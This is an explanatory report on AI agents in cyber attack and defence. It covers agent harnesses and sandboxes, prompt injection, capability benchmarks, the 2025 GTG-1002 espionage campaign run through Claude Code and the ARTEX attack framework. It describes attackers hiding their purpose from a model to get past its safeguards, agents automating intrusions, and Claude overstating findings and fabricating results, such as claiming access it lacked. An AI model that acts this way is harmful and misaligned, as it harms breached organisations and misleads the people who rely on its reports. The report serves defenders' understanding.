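# AI agents in cyber attack and defence: coding agents, browser agents and autonomous exposure validation

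## How AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, and the security work they now do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next one. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can open files, run programs, visit web pages and send messages, sometimes for hours, before reporting back to the person who set the task. Software developers adopted agents early, and in 2025 and 2026 the same systems spread through computer security. Attackers have used them to break into networks, and defenders use them to find weaknesses, repair software and investigate intrusions. Outsiders have also turned agents against their owners, and a few agents have entered real systems without anyone's permission.

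Every agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. On its own, the model can only take in text and produce text. The harness gives it tools, memory, limits and a loop to work in. Much of an agent's risk depends on the harness, because the same model can do great damage in one harness and none in another.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, combines the user's goal with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the machine, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for a specific action, such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything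 back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which ends the turn. A turn may include hundreds of calls.

Codex also has a planning tool, which the model uses to list steps and revise them as it works. The plan is text in the prompt like everything else, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test checks that an order placed on 31 January with one month's delivery arrives on the last day of February. The agent's first tool call runs all the shop's tests. 211 pass and one fails, and the output shows that the program returned 3 March instead of the last day of February. The second call opens the file that calculates dates, where the code adds one to the month and leaves the day unchanged. The third edits the file so that a day that does not exist is replaced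 by the last day of the month. The fourth runs the tests again. The February test now passes, but a test for December orders fails because the edit broke the change from December to January. The agent corrects the edit, reruns the tests, gets 212 passes and writes the developer a short summary of the change.

The request didn't mention December. An ordinary script would have stopped at the error or carried on regardless, but the agent had the error message in its prompt and could choose a different next step. The task also suits an agent because the tests clearly pass or fail after every attempt.

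### What the harness adds

An agent's tools determine what it can reach. A coding agent's basic tool is the command line, which lets it do nearly everything a person at the keyboard can. Connectors give agents access to outside services such as ticket systems, databases, mail accounts and security scanners. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets one service work with many different agents.

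The harness also manages memory. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole history with each request. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle per call. This limit is measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that providers use to set prices. When a long task nears the limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. Any detail left out of that version may be lost for the rest of the task, and it could be a restriction the user gave at the start. Some harnesses also save notes to files for later sessions.

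Sub-agents are a way around the same limit. A lead agent splits a job, gives each part to a sub-agent that starts with an empty context window, and collects the findings. Ten sub-agents can examine ten servers at once without filling the lead agent's window with raw output.

Permissions limit which actions the agent may take. A sandbox isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine or the network. At an approval point, the harness pauses until a person approves. Codex's prompt lists the folders the agent may write to, describes its network access and tells it when to ask for approval. In the shop example, the agent could edit files inside the project folder without approval, but might need it to download a new software library.

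An instruction in the prompt influences what the model chooses, but the model can misread or disregard it. A working sandbox is a stronger limit because it blocks prohibited actions whatever the model chooses. Codex's sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex itself supplies, so tools that arrive through connectors have to enforce their own limits. If a connector's limits are weak, even a strict sandbox does not effectively confine the agent. Requiring human approval for every command slows the agent down, and a person who sees fifty requests an hour is unlikely to read them all.

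Tool results, whoever wrote them, reach the model as text in the same prompt as the user's instructions. This makes it possible to carry out prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment in someone else's code, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Codex's prompt labels its parts and ranks them, with the system's and developer's messages above the user's. These labels work only if the model follows them, and they don't enforce a separation between instructions and data. Prompt injection has already caused problems for browser agents in particular.

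### Coding agents, browser agents and enterprise copilots

The harm a mistaken or manipulated agent can do depends on what it can read, what it can change and whose permissions it uses. These vary by product, and the table shows the usual arrangement.

| Kind of agent | What it can read | What it can change | Whose access rights it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: reads, writes and runs code on a developer's machine or a server | Source code, documentation, command output, sometimes passwords and keys stored on the machine | Files, installed software, and other systems that the machine can reach | The developer's account, or an account set up for automated jobs |
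| Browser agent: reads pages, clicks and types for a user | Public web pages, plus webmail, shops and other sites where the user has logged in | Whatever the user could change by clicking and typing, such as messages, orders and account settings | The user's own logged-in sessions |
| Enterprise copilot: an assistant connected to a company's mail, files and internal systems | Mail, documents, chats and internal records | Often only drafts and summaries, but also records and outgoing mail where the company allows it | The employee who asks, or a shared account with wider rights |

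A browser agent reads the most text written by strangers, since anyone can publish a web page, and its clicks can look just like the user's to a website. A coding agent usually encounters less hostile material but has more powerful tools, and a developer's machine often holds keys to a company's servers. An enterprise copilot can expose a great deal even if it can't run commands, because it can search years of mail and documents in seconds. If its account has wider access than the employee using it, it can also reveal files that the employee isn't allowed to open.

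### Attack chains and the defender's tasks

An attack on an organisation is usually a sequence of steps, which security specialists call an attack chain, from first contact with the target to the attacker's goal. The attacker begins by learning what the organisation exposes to the internet and who works there. The attacker then gets into a first machine, perhaps through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Once inside, the attacker looks around, secures a way back in and tries to gain privileged access, meaning control of an account or system with administrator-level rights. The attacker then moves from machine to machine towards whatever is valuable, and copies it, locks it up for ransom or destroys it. At each stage the attacker uses what they have found to decide what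 to try next, much as the coding agent used the December failure to decide on its next edit.

Defenders start work well before any intrusion, by looking for vulnerabilities in code and running systems. This tends to produce long lists, and many of the entries are harmless in practice, so somebody has to prove which ones matter. One way is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Another is exposure validation, the repeated, authorised testing of whether known or suspected weaknesses can be exploited. Defenders then make repairs as with the shop's date bug, by changing the code or the setting and checking that nothing else broke.

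Once an organisation's systems are running, a security operations centre (a team and its tools) watches them, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Many alerts are false alarms. To tell them from real ones, the team gathers records from several places and works out what happened. If an intruder is inside, the team contains the damage by cutting off machines, disabling accounts and replacing keys. Cutting off the wrong machine can halt the organisation's business.

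The same ability serves attackers and defenders because their technical work overlaps heavily. To prove that a vulnerability is real, a tester does what an attacker would do, up to an agreed point. Both need an agent that can read an unfamiliar system, guess where it is weak, test the guess and learn from errors. They differ in authorisation and scope (the systems and actions that a test or task is allowed to include) rather than in the skills they need. A developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but a hired tester and an attacker may make the same request.

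The UK government's AI Security Institute expects frontier AI to strengthen attackers as well as defenders, and notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

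Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from AI agents. A defender has to close every important route into a system, any one of which could let an attacker in. But the defender can read the source code and internal records, and can test openly. Repair is probably the defender's bottleneck, because after an agent writes a fix, the company still has to test it and install it everywhere.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

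Early AI agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps. If every step in a task of that length must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*³². That is about 19% when *p* is 95%, and about 72% when *p* is 99%. An improvement of four percentage points per step, which would be hardly noticeable in a short demonstration, nearly quadruples the chance of finishing.

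Recovering from errors raises the success rate even more. Suppose the agent still succeeds 95% of the time at each step, but notices every failure and can try once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Each step therefore succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole task about 92% of the time. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the whole task succeeds about 43% of the time. Much of the benefit depends on clear feedback, such as a failing test or a rejected login. Some security benchmarks now test recovery directly, including one that requires a complete attack workflow with recovery from intermediate failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on that benchmark of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

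Real steps are not independent, so estimates that assume they are can be too high or too low. A wrong guess about a network's layout can make every later step fail, and retrying with the same guess doesn't help. In the extreme case, an agent completes every step on 95% of targets and none on the other 5%. Its success rate is then 95% both per step and for the whole task, and retries don't raise it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar but less extreme pattern for an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

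Attackers can also tolerate a lower success rate than defenders. An attacker with a 19% chance against each of ten separate targets has about an 88% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent and no early failure raises the alarm. A company that lets an agent disable accounts on its own network could not accept a failure rate anywhere near 81%.

### How long a task agents can complete

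The time horizon is the usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It also runs each agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon, at which it predicts success 80% of the time, is shorter.

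The figure measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. Separate jobs are not added together, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour problems. This matters in security, where a lot of work consists of many small, separate jobs. Checking a thousand servers for the same flaw takes a person weeks, but it can be split into a thousand short tasks that agents can do in parallel.

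The horizon for software work grew quickly during 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The second estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. In November METR published a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

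The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

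Agents do less well on the work that companies give them. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That figure is an average, and results vary widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) compares the 79% success rate on those checks with a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

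Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such internal data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. Naam estimates that real-work horizons at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is real, but part of it arises because the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and a two-hour task is one that a newcomer could do in two hours. Company work depends on project knowledge that outsiders lack. This difference is a concern for security because an intruder in an unfamiliar network is also a newcomer, so METR's tasks may resemble the intruder's work more than the in-house engineer's.

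Agents are further behind on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so provide plenty of practice for training. Breaking into a system is also easy to check, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. But it may take days to establish whether a login at 3 a.m. came from an intruder or a colleague abroad. This suggests that agents are further along at exploiting weaknesses than at investigating alerts, though this is an inference from research tasks and may not hold for security work.

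AISI measures horizons for cyber work separately, by testing whether models can identify and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It uses the stricter 80% standard and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends and came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of which takes twelve. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

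So there is no trustworthy current estimate of how long a cyber task agents can complete, only a minimum of several hours at high reliability on isolated exercises. Real networks also have alarms, dead ends and people who respond. AISI now uses simulated networks to get closer to those conditions. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

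Training, filters and account checks are meant to stop a model from helping with misuse. They protect much less when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

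## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in accounts using its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how a group of spies used the agent to break into organisations, with people stepping in at only a few points. Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state.

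The group went after roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four, some of which yielded sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that the US government had not been breached, but wouldn't say whether the group had tried to breach it.

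In sworn testimony to Congress that December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, said the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

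### How people and agents divided the work

The operators built a harness around Claude Code. It divided each campaign into technical tasks, gave them to sub-agents and tracked the results, so a campaign could stop and resume over several days. Connectors let the agents run ordinary security software. The operators hid the purpose of the work from the model.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages.

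| Stage | What the agents did | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisation and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and listed hundreds of services | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding a way in | Looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested attack code, reported what would work | Approved the move to active exploitation |
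| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and keys, tested where each one worked, moved between systems | Reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage of the attack | Used the records to plan, and apparently passed access on to other teams |

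In one example in the report, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes how the agents adapted to unexpected infrastructure inside one victim's network and gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final transfer to the attackers' machine. In the November report's database example, the agent downloaded the results itself and the operator only approved the selection. The two accounts may describe different victims. If they describe the same one, people played a larger part in extracting the data than Anthropic first reported.

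### What the 80 to 90% figure counts

The campaign became famous for one number. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by hand. They also took in far more data than they wrote out as text, which Anthropic reads as a sign that they were analysing stolen material themselves and not explaining it to someone. (A shorter post that Anthropic published alongside the report first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected it the next day.)

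This is good evidence that software was driving the attack. Expressing it as a percentage requires a unit, though, and Anthropic doesn't use a consistent one. The report refers to tactical work and puts the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort", while Graham's written testimony counts campaign tasks. Neither includes the actual count. Working time doesn't obviously fit either, since the operator's share of it ranges from about 1% to 14% in the two examples.

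The agents' share of the work depends heavily on what counts as one task. Suppose a campaign consists of 40 tasks, of which agents do 34 and a person does the other six, all approvals. The agents' share is 85%. If the harness splits each of the agents' tasks in two, they do 68 of 74 tasks, or 92%, although the attack is the same and still stops if the person withholds one approval.

The figure also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the harness, and that this was the hardest part of the system. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in the same article that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks AI sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Ordinary scanning software sends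 thousands of probes after a single command, so a count of operations would have made many attacks look highly automated long before language models.

Anthropic's 90% figure is the agents' share of the work, including the work that failed, so it could be that high even for an intrusion that never succeeded. Some of the scepticism misreads it as a success rate. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to struggle with them.

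Attacks in which agents do a large share of the work are not necessarily very harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers later cases, notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Graham's preliminary estimate that the agents did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator is more useful for judging the threat, because it describes the labour an attacker saves. Anthropic has not published a method for that estimate either.

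### Invented results and the need for review

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might report having entered an internal system when it hadn't. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gives no error rate, so it is hard to say how large an obstacle it was.

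Some false reports are easy to catch, such as a wrong password, which a harness can check by trying it. But there is no such test for whether a document is secret or valuable, so someone who knows the subject has to read it. If an agent wrongly records that it controls a server, the mistake can pass into later tasks and sessions through the campaign's shared records.

Human review between stages limits this damage. Klein told CyberScoop that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not test them until a person had checked the list. Anthropic estimates that each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points.

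Unreliable output is probably only one reason for the approvals. Breaking in and taking data out can set off an alarm, and a spy agency would want to decide when to take that risk even if its AI agents never made a mistake. Even with later models, people were still choosing the targets and reviewing the results in the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, including those where agents worked for hours or days with little supervision.

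### What outsiders could check

Published accounts of intrusions usually include indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic's report had none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* adds that the report didn't name any of the security tools involved. It contrasts Anthropic with the security firm Volexity, which published indicators for its October 2025 report on another group with suspected links to China that also used language models.

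Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That would help those recipients, but nobody else can test Anthropic's account. The decision not to publish the indicators may have done less practical harm than it seems, because the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont, one of the sharpest critics, also observed that security products could already detect the techniques in the report.

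Anthropic later disclosed more detail. Guru and colleagues described the course of one intrusion and matched the group's activity to 30 known techniques. The September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups, but it covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it does not help anyone search for traces of GTG-1002.

The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use as a common reference. The entry was added in version 19, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) dates to 28 April 2026. It gives defenders the list of techniques that critics had found missing. However, it is weak confirmation of Anthropic's account, because it follows that account closely and mentions no separate investigation. It is also more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, referring to a "likely China nexus", whereas Anthropic has high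 confidence that it was a state-sponsored group.

Anthropic based that attribution on technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers' location, on targets that matched known Chinese interests, and on the operators' schedule, which followed Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. Office hours are poor evidence of state employment, since a contractor or a criminal in the same time zone might keep them too. The network evidence would be stronger, but Anthropic has not published it. China's foreign ministry said the company had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

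Several critics wondered why Chinese spies would use an American product whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted the US government to notice. Graham's explanation, that the group simply wanted the best model available, seems more likely. Suspected Russian and Chinese-speaking espionage groups kept using Claude in 2026, after Anthropic had shown publicly that it could catch such users, and it seems unlikely that all of them wanted to be noticed.

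### A company reporting on its own product

All the published detail about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and the company had something to gain from the story. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused it of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Graham used the case in Congress to argue for keeping export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when the September 2026 report came out, WDBO reported.

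The story also embarrassed Anthropic, because it showed that the company's safeguards had failed against a determined user for up to two weeks and that its model had misreported its own results. The victims and authorities that Anthropic says it notified could contradict a fabricated incident, and Graham repeated the main facts under oath. The commercial motive is therefore a better reason to distrust the superlatives and the round percentage than to doubt that the intrusions happened.

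Independent evidence, including Volexity's findings, supports the wider trend, though not this campaign specifically. Google also reported in November 2025 that hackers linked to the Russian government had attacked Ukraine with malware that used an AI model to generate its instructions.

### Ordinary tools and few breaches

Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI's contribution to that of decades-old hacking toolkits, which were useful but did not make attacks much more severe. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

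Anthropic's later data support the critics on the same point. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts rated as low risk used more. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which the researchers attributed to the way its harness linked the steps together. Anthropic designed the scale and gives extra points for the use of agentic coding tools, so the score is not independent support for that view. The remaining disagreement is over whether it matters that familiar steps now need far fewer people.

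The group breached four of its 30 targets, or 13%, and Ars Technica asked whether it would have done better with traditional methods. Nobody has the data to answer that, but even with a lower success rate, agents could produce more breaches per person. Suppose ten specialists working by hand would have breached eight of the targets in the same time, or 0.8 each. If Graham's estimate of the labour is right, a single operator with agents breached four. This comparison leaves out the work of building the harness, though that work is spread over every campaign that reuses it.

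### The same method in other hands

Anthropic reported that by September 2026 the way of working it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It also took less effort to set up, because publicly available frameworks reproduced much of the harness that GTG-1002's operators had to build for themselves. Several of the operations Anthropic described ran on these frameworks or on versions derived from them.

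A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone and using stolen access keys to operate without paying, got into at least 14 of 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations, and its agents kept searching for new vulnerabilities while their owners were away. The attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment.

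One of these cases has some outside support. Microsoft had published its own report in July 2026 on a method, also described by Anthropic, that a Russian espionage group used to steal data from hotel guests. That report supports the account of the intrusions, though not Anthropic's account of what the agents did in them.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and most misuse was different. Among the 832 banned accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

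Anthropic responded by improving its detection of misuse and, on its most capable models, by blocking some prohibited requests as they arrive. Both measures work only when attackers send their requests through the company's systems, which Graham told Congress was how Anthropic had caught GTG-1002. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with a provider, so published cases like these can't show how common the method has become.

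## ARTEX: a penetration-testing tool used for attacks in 2026

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own harness, but within a year attackers could download one called ARTEX. A Chinese security engineer published this open-source penetration-testing harness in July 2026. It coordinates several agents but has no model of its own, so each user connects it to another supplier's model. The developer said it was for authorised tests within a defined scope, but the software can't establish who owns a server or what its owner has allowed. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice to organisations dated 13 November.

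The user describes a goal in ordinary language in a web console on their own server. Together, the agents cover every stage from reconnaissance to copying data out. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), based on a look inside consoles that attackers were running, reports that operators could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, people had approved the moves between stages.

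### Why withdrawal did not end its use

On 8 October 2026 the developer removed the code from its public hosting site. In an accompanying statement, the developer said that others had misused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and announced that there would be no more public versions (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

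The withdrawal ended the developer's public updates but had little other effect. ARTEX runs on its operator's server, so removing the original code does not affect copies already in use. Anyone who had downloaded the source code could also change, rename and republish it. An English translation appeared on the day of the withdrawal, and by 24 November users had made more than 6,900 copies of it to build on, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The FBI also mentions archived copies and a commercial edition.

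The developer also had no accounts to ban, whereas Anthropic banned those used by GTG-1002. Only the model's supplier can cut off users this way, and an operator who loses access to one model can connect another.

The security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles reachable over the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after 8 October.

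The withdrawal didn't stop the spread, but these figures don't show that it caused the surge either. Use was already growing quickly. Most of the 831 consoles that appeared before the withdrawal probably date from September and early October, since there were so few in August. The withdrawal also coincided with a burst of publicity. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out on 7 October, one day before the developer acted, and the news may have attracted far more users than the withdrawal put off.

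### What the console counts measure

Other published counts are much lower than Intezer's. Check Point and Censys, a company that scans the internet, both released figures on 5 November. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible at the time. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, gives Censys's figure of 1,465 hosts running exposed copies. Check Point's live count is the one comparable with Censys's, and the two differ by about 10%. That is unsurprising for separate scans, since the set of exposed systems changes daily and the median console in Intezer's data stayed reachable for only eight days.

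| Who counted | Figure | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, in Lake | 1,465 | Hosts running an exposed copy, early November |
| Check Point | 1,608 | Live, publicly accessible copies, early November |
| Check Point | 2,557 | Systems that had hosted ARTEX, including those no longer live |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | About 4,200 | Consoles online at some point in the last week of the data |
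| Intezer, in The Hacker News | 8,427 | Every internet address with an exposed console, 1 June to 24 November |

Growth during November explains only part of the gap between Check Point's total and Intezer's. At 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week, Intezer's running total would have been about 4,400 to 6,000 on 5 November, roughly twice Check Point's figure. Intezer also counts a console again whenever it moves to a new address and includes renamed versions of the software, either of which could explain some of the difference.

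Researchers and authorised testers run many of the consoles, so none of these figures is a count of attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies were in use alongside other malicious tools. Even that tenth may include authorised testers, who use some of the same software. But internet scans miss consoles behind firewalls, and the FBI thinks there are likely to be significantly more installations than the scans suggest.

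### Which models the operators chose

ARTEX works with both American models, such as Claude and GPT, and Chinese ones. The FBI reports that installations controlled by attackers most often use Chinese models, predominantly DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributes this to the models' balance of capability and low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when they are used this way.

Price matters a great deal when most attempts fail. Suppose an operator sends agents against 2,000 organisations and each attempt uses five million tokens. The campaign costs $3,000 at $0.30 per million tokens and $100,000 at $10. If the cheaper model breaks into 20 targets, each break-in costs $150. The more expensive model would have to break into a third of all the targets to match that cost.

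An attacker targeting one particular ministry has less reason to economise. Even so, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used DeepSeek and one other commercial model against several high-value targets. Operators may lose little capability by choosing such models. Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, and recent open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in AISI's cyber tests.

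### The South Korean financial firms

Between late September and early October 2026, an intruder broke into several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The intruder took the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. The attacks also exposed credit card details and caused some outages, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises the news site BleepingComputer's reporting.

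Much of what is known comes from files the intruder carelessly left exposed. CrowdStrike found servers with publicly accessible folders containing ARTEX settings, Claude Code session histories and the agents' saved notes. The targets in these records overlapped with the institutions already in the news, which allowed a high-confidence link between the servers and the reported attacks. This is better evidence than outsiders had for the GTG-1002 campaign, because it comes from the attacker's files and from a company that didn't supply the model.

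The records also show that a harness's name doesn't reliably identify the model it runs. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The intruder used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the American model Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, but it can run other companies' models. Bot Mutiny points out that the published account doesn't establish which model ran the remaining sessions. Reports that "Claude agents" attacked the banks may therefore be wrong about the model.

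The intruder's identity and motive are less clear. CrowdStrike found personal details that may point to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), but it could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the attacks. The FBI calls the attacks financially motivated, but the records reportedly contain no specific plan to make money. Both descriptions could be right if the intruder took the data intending to find a buyer later.

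### The ConnectWise Cloud Backup compromise

ConnectWise sells IT management software. Its Cloud Backup service protects data that customers keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so it needs standing permission to enter each customer's systems. An attacker who steals the service's credentials can try to use the same permission. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches customers through their supplier.

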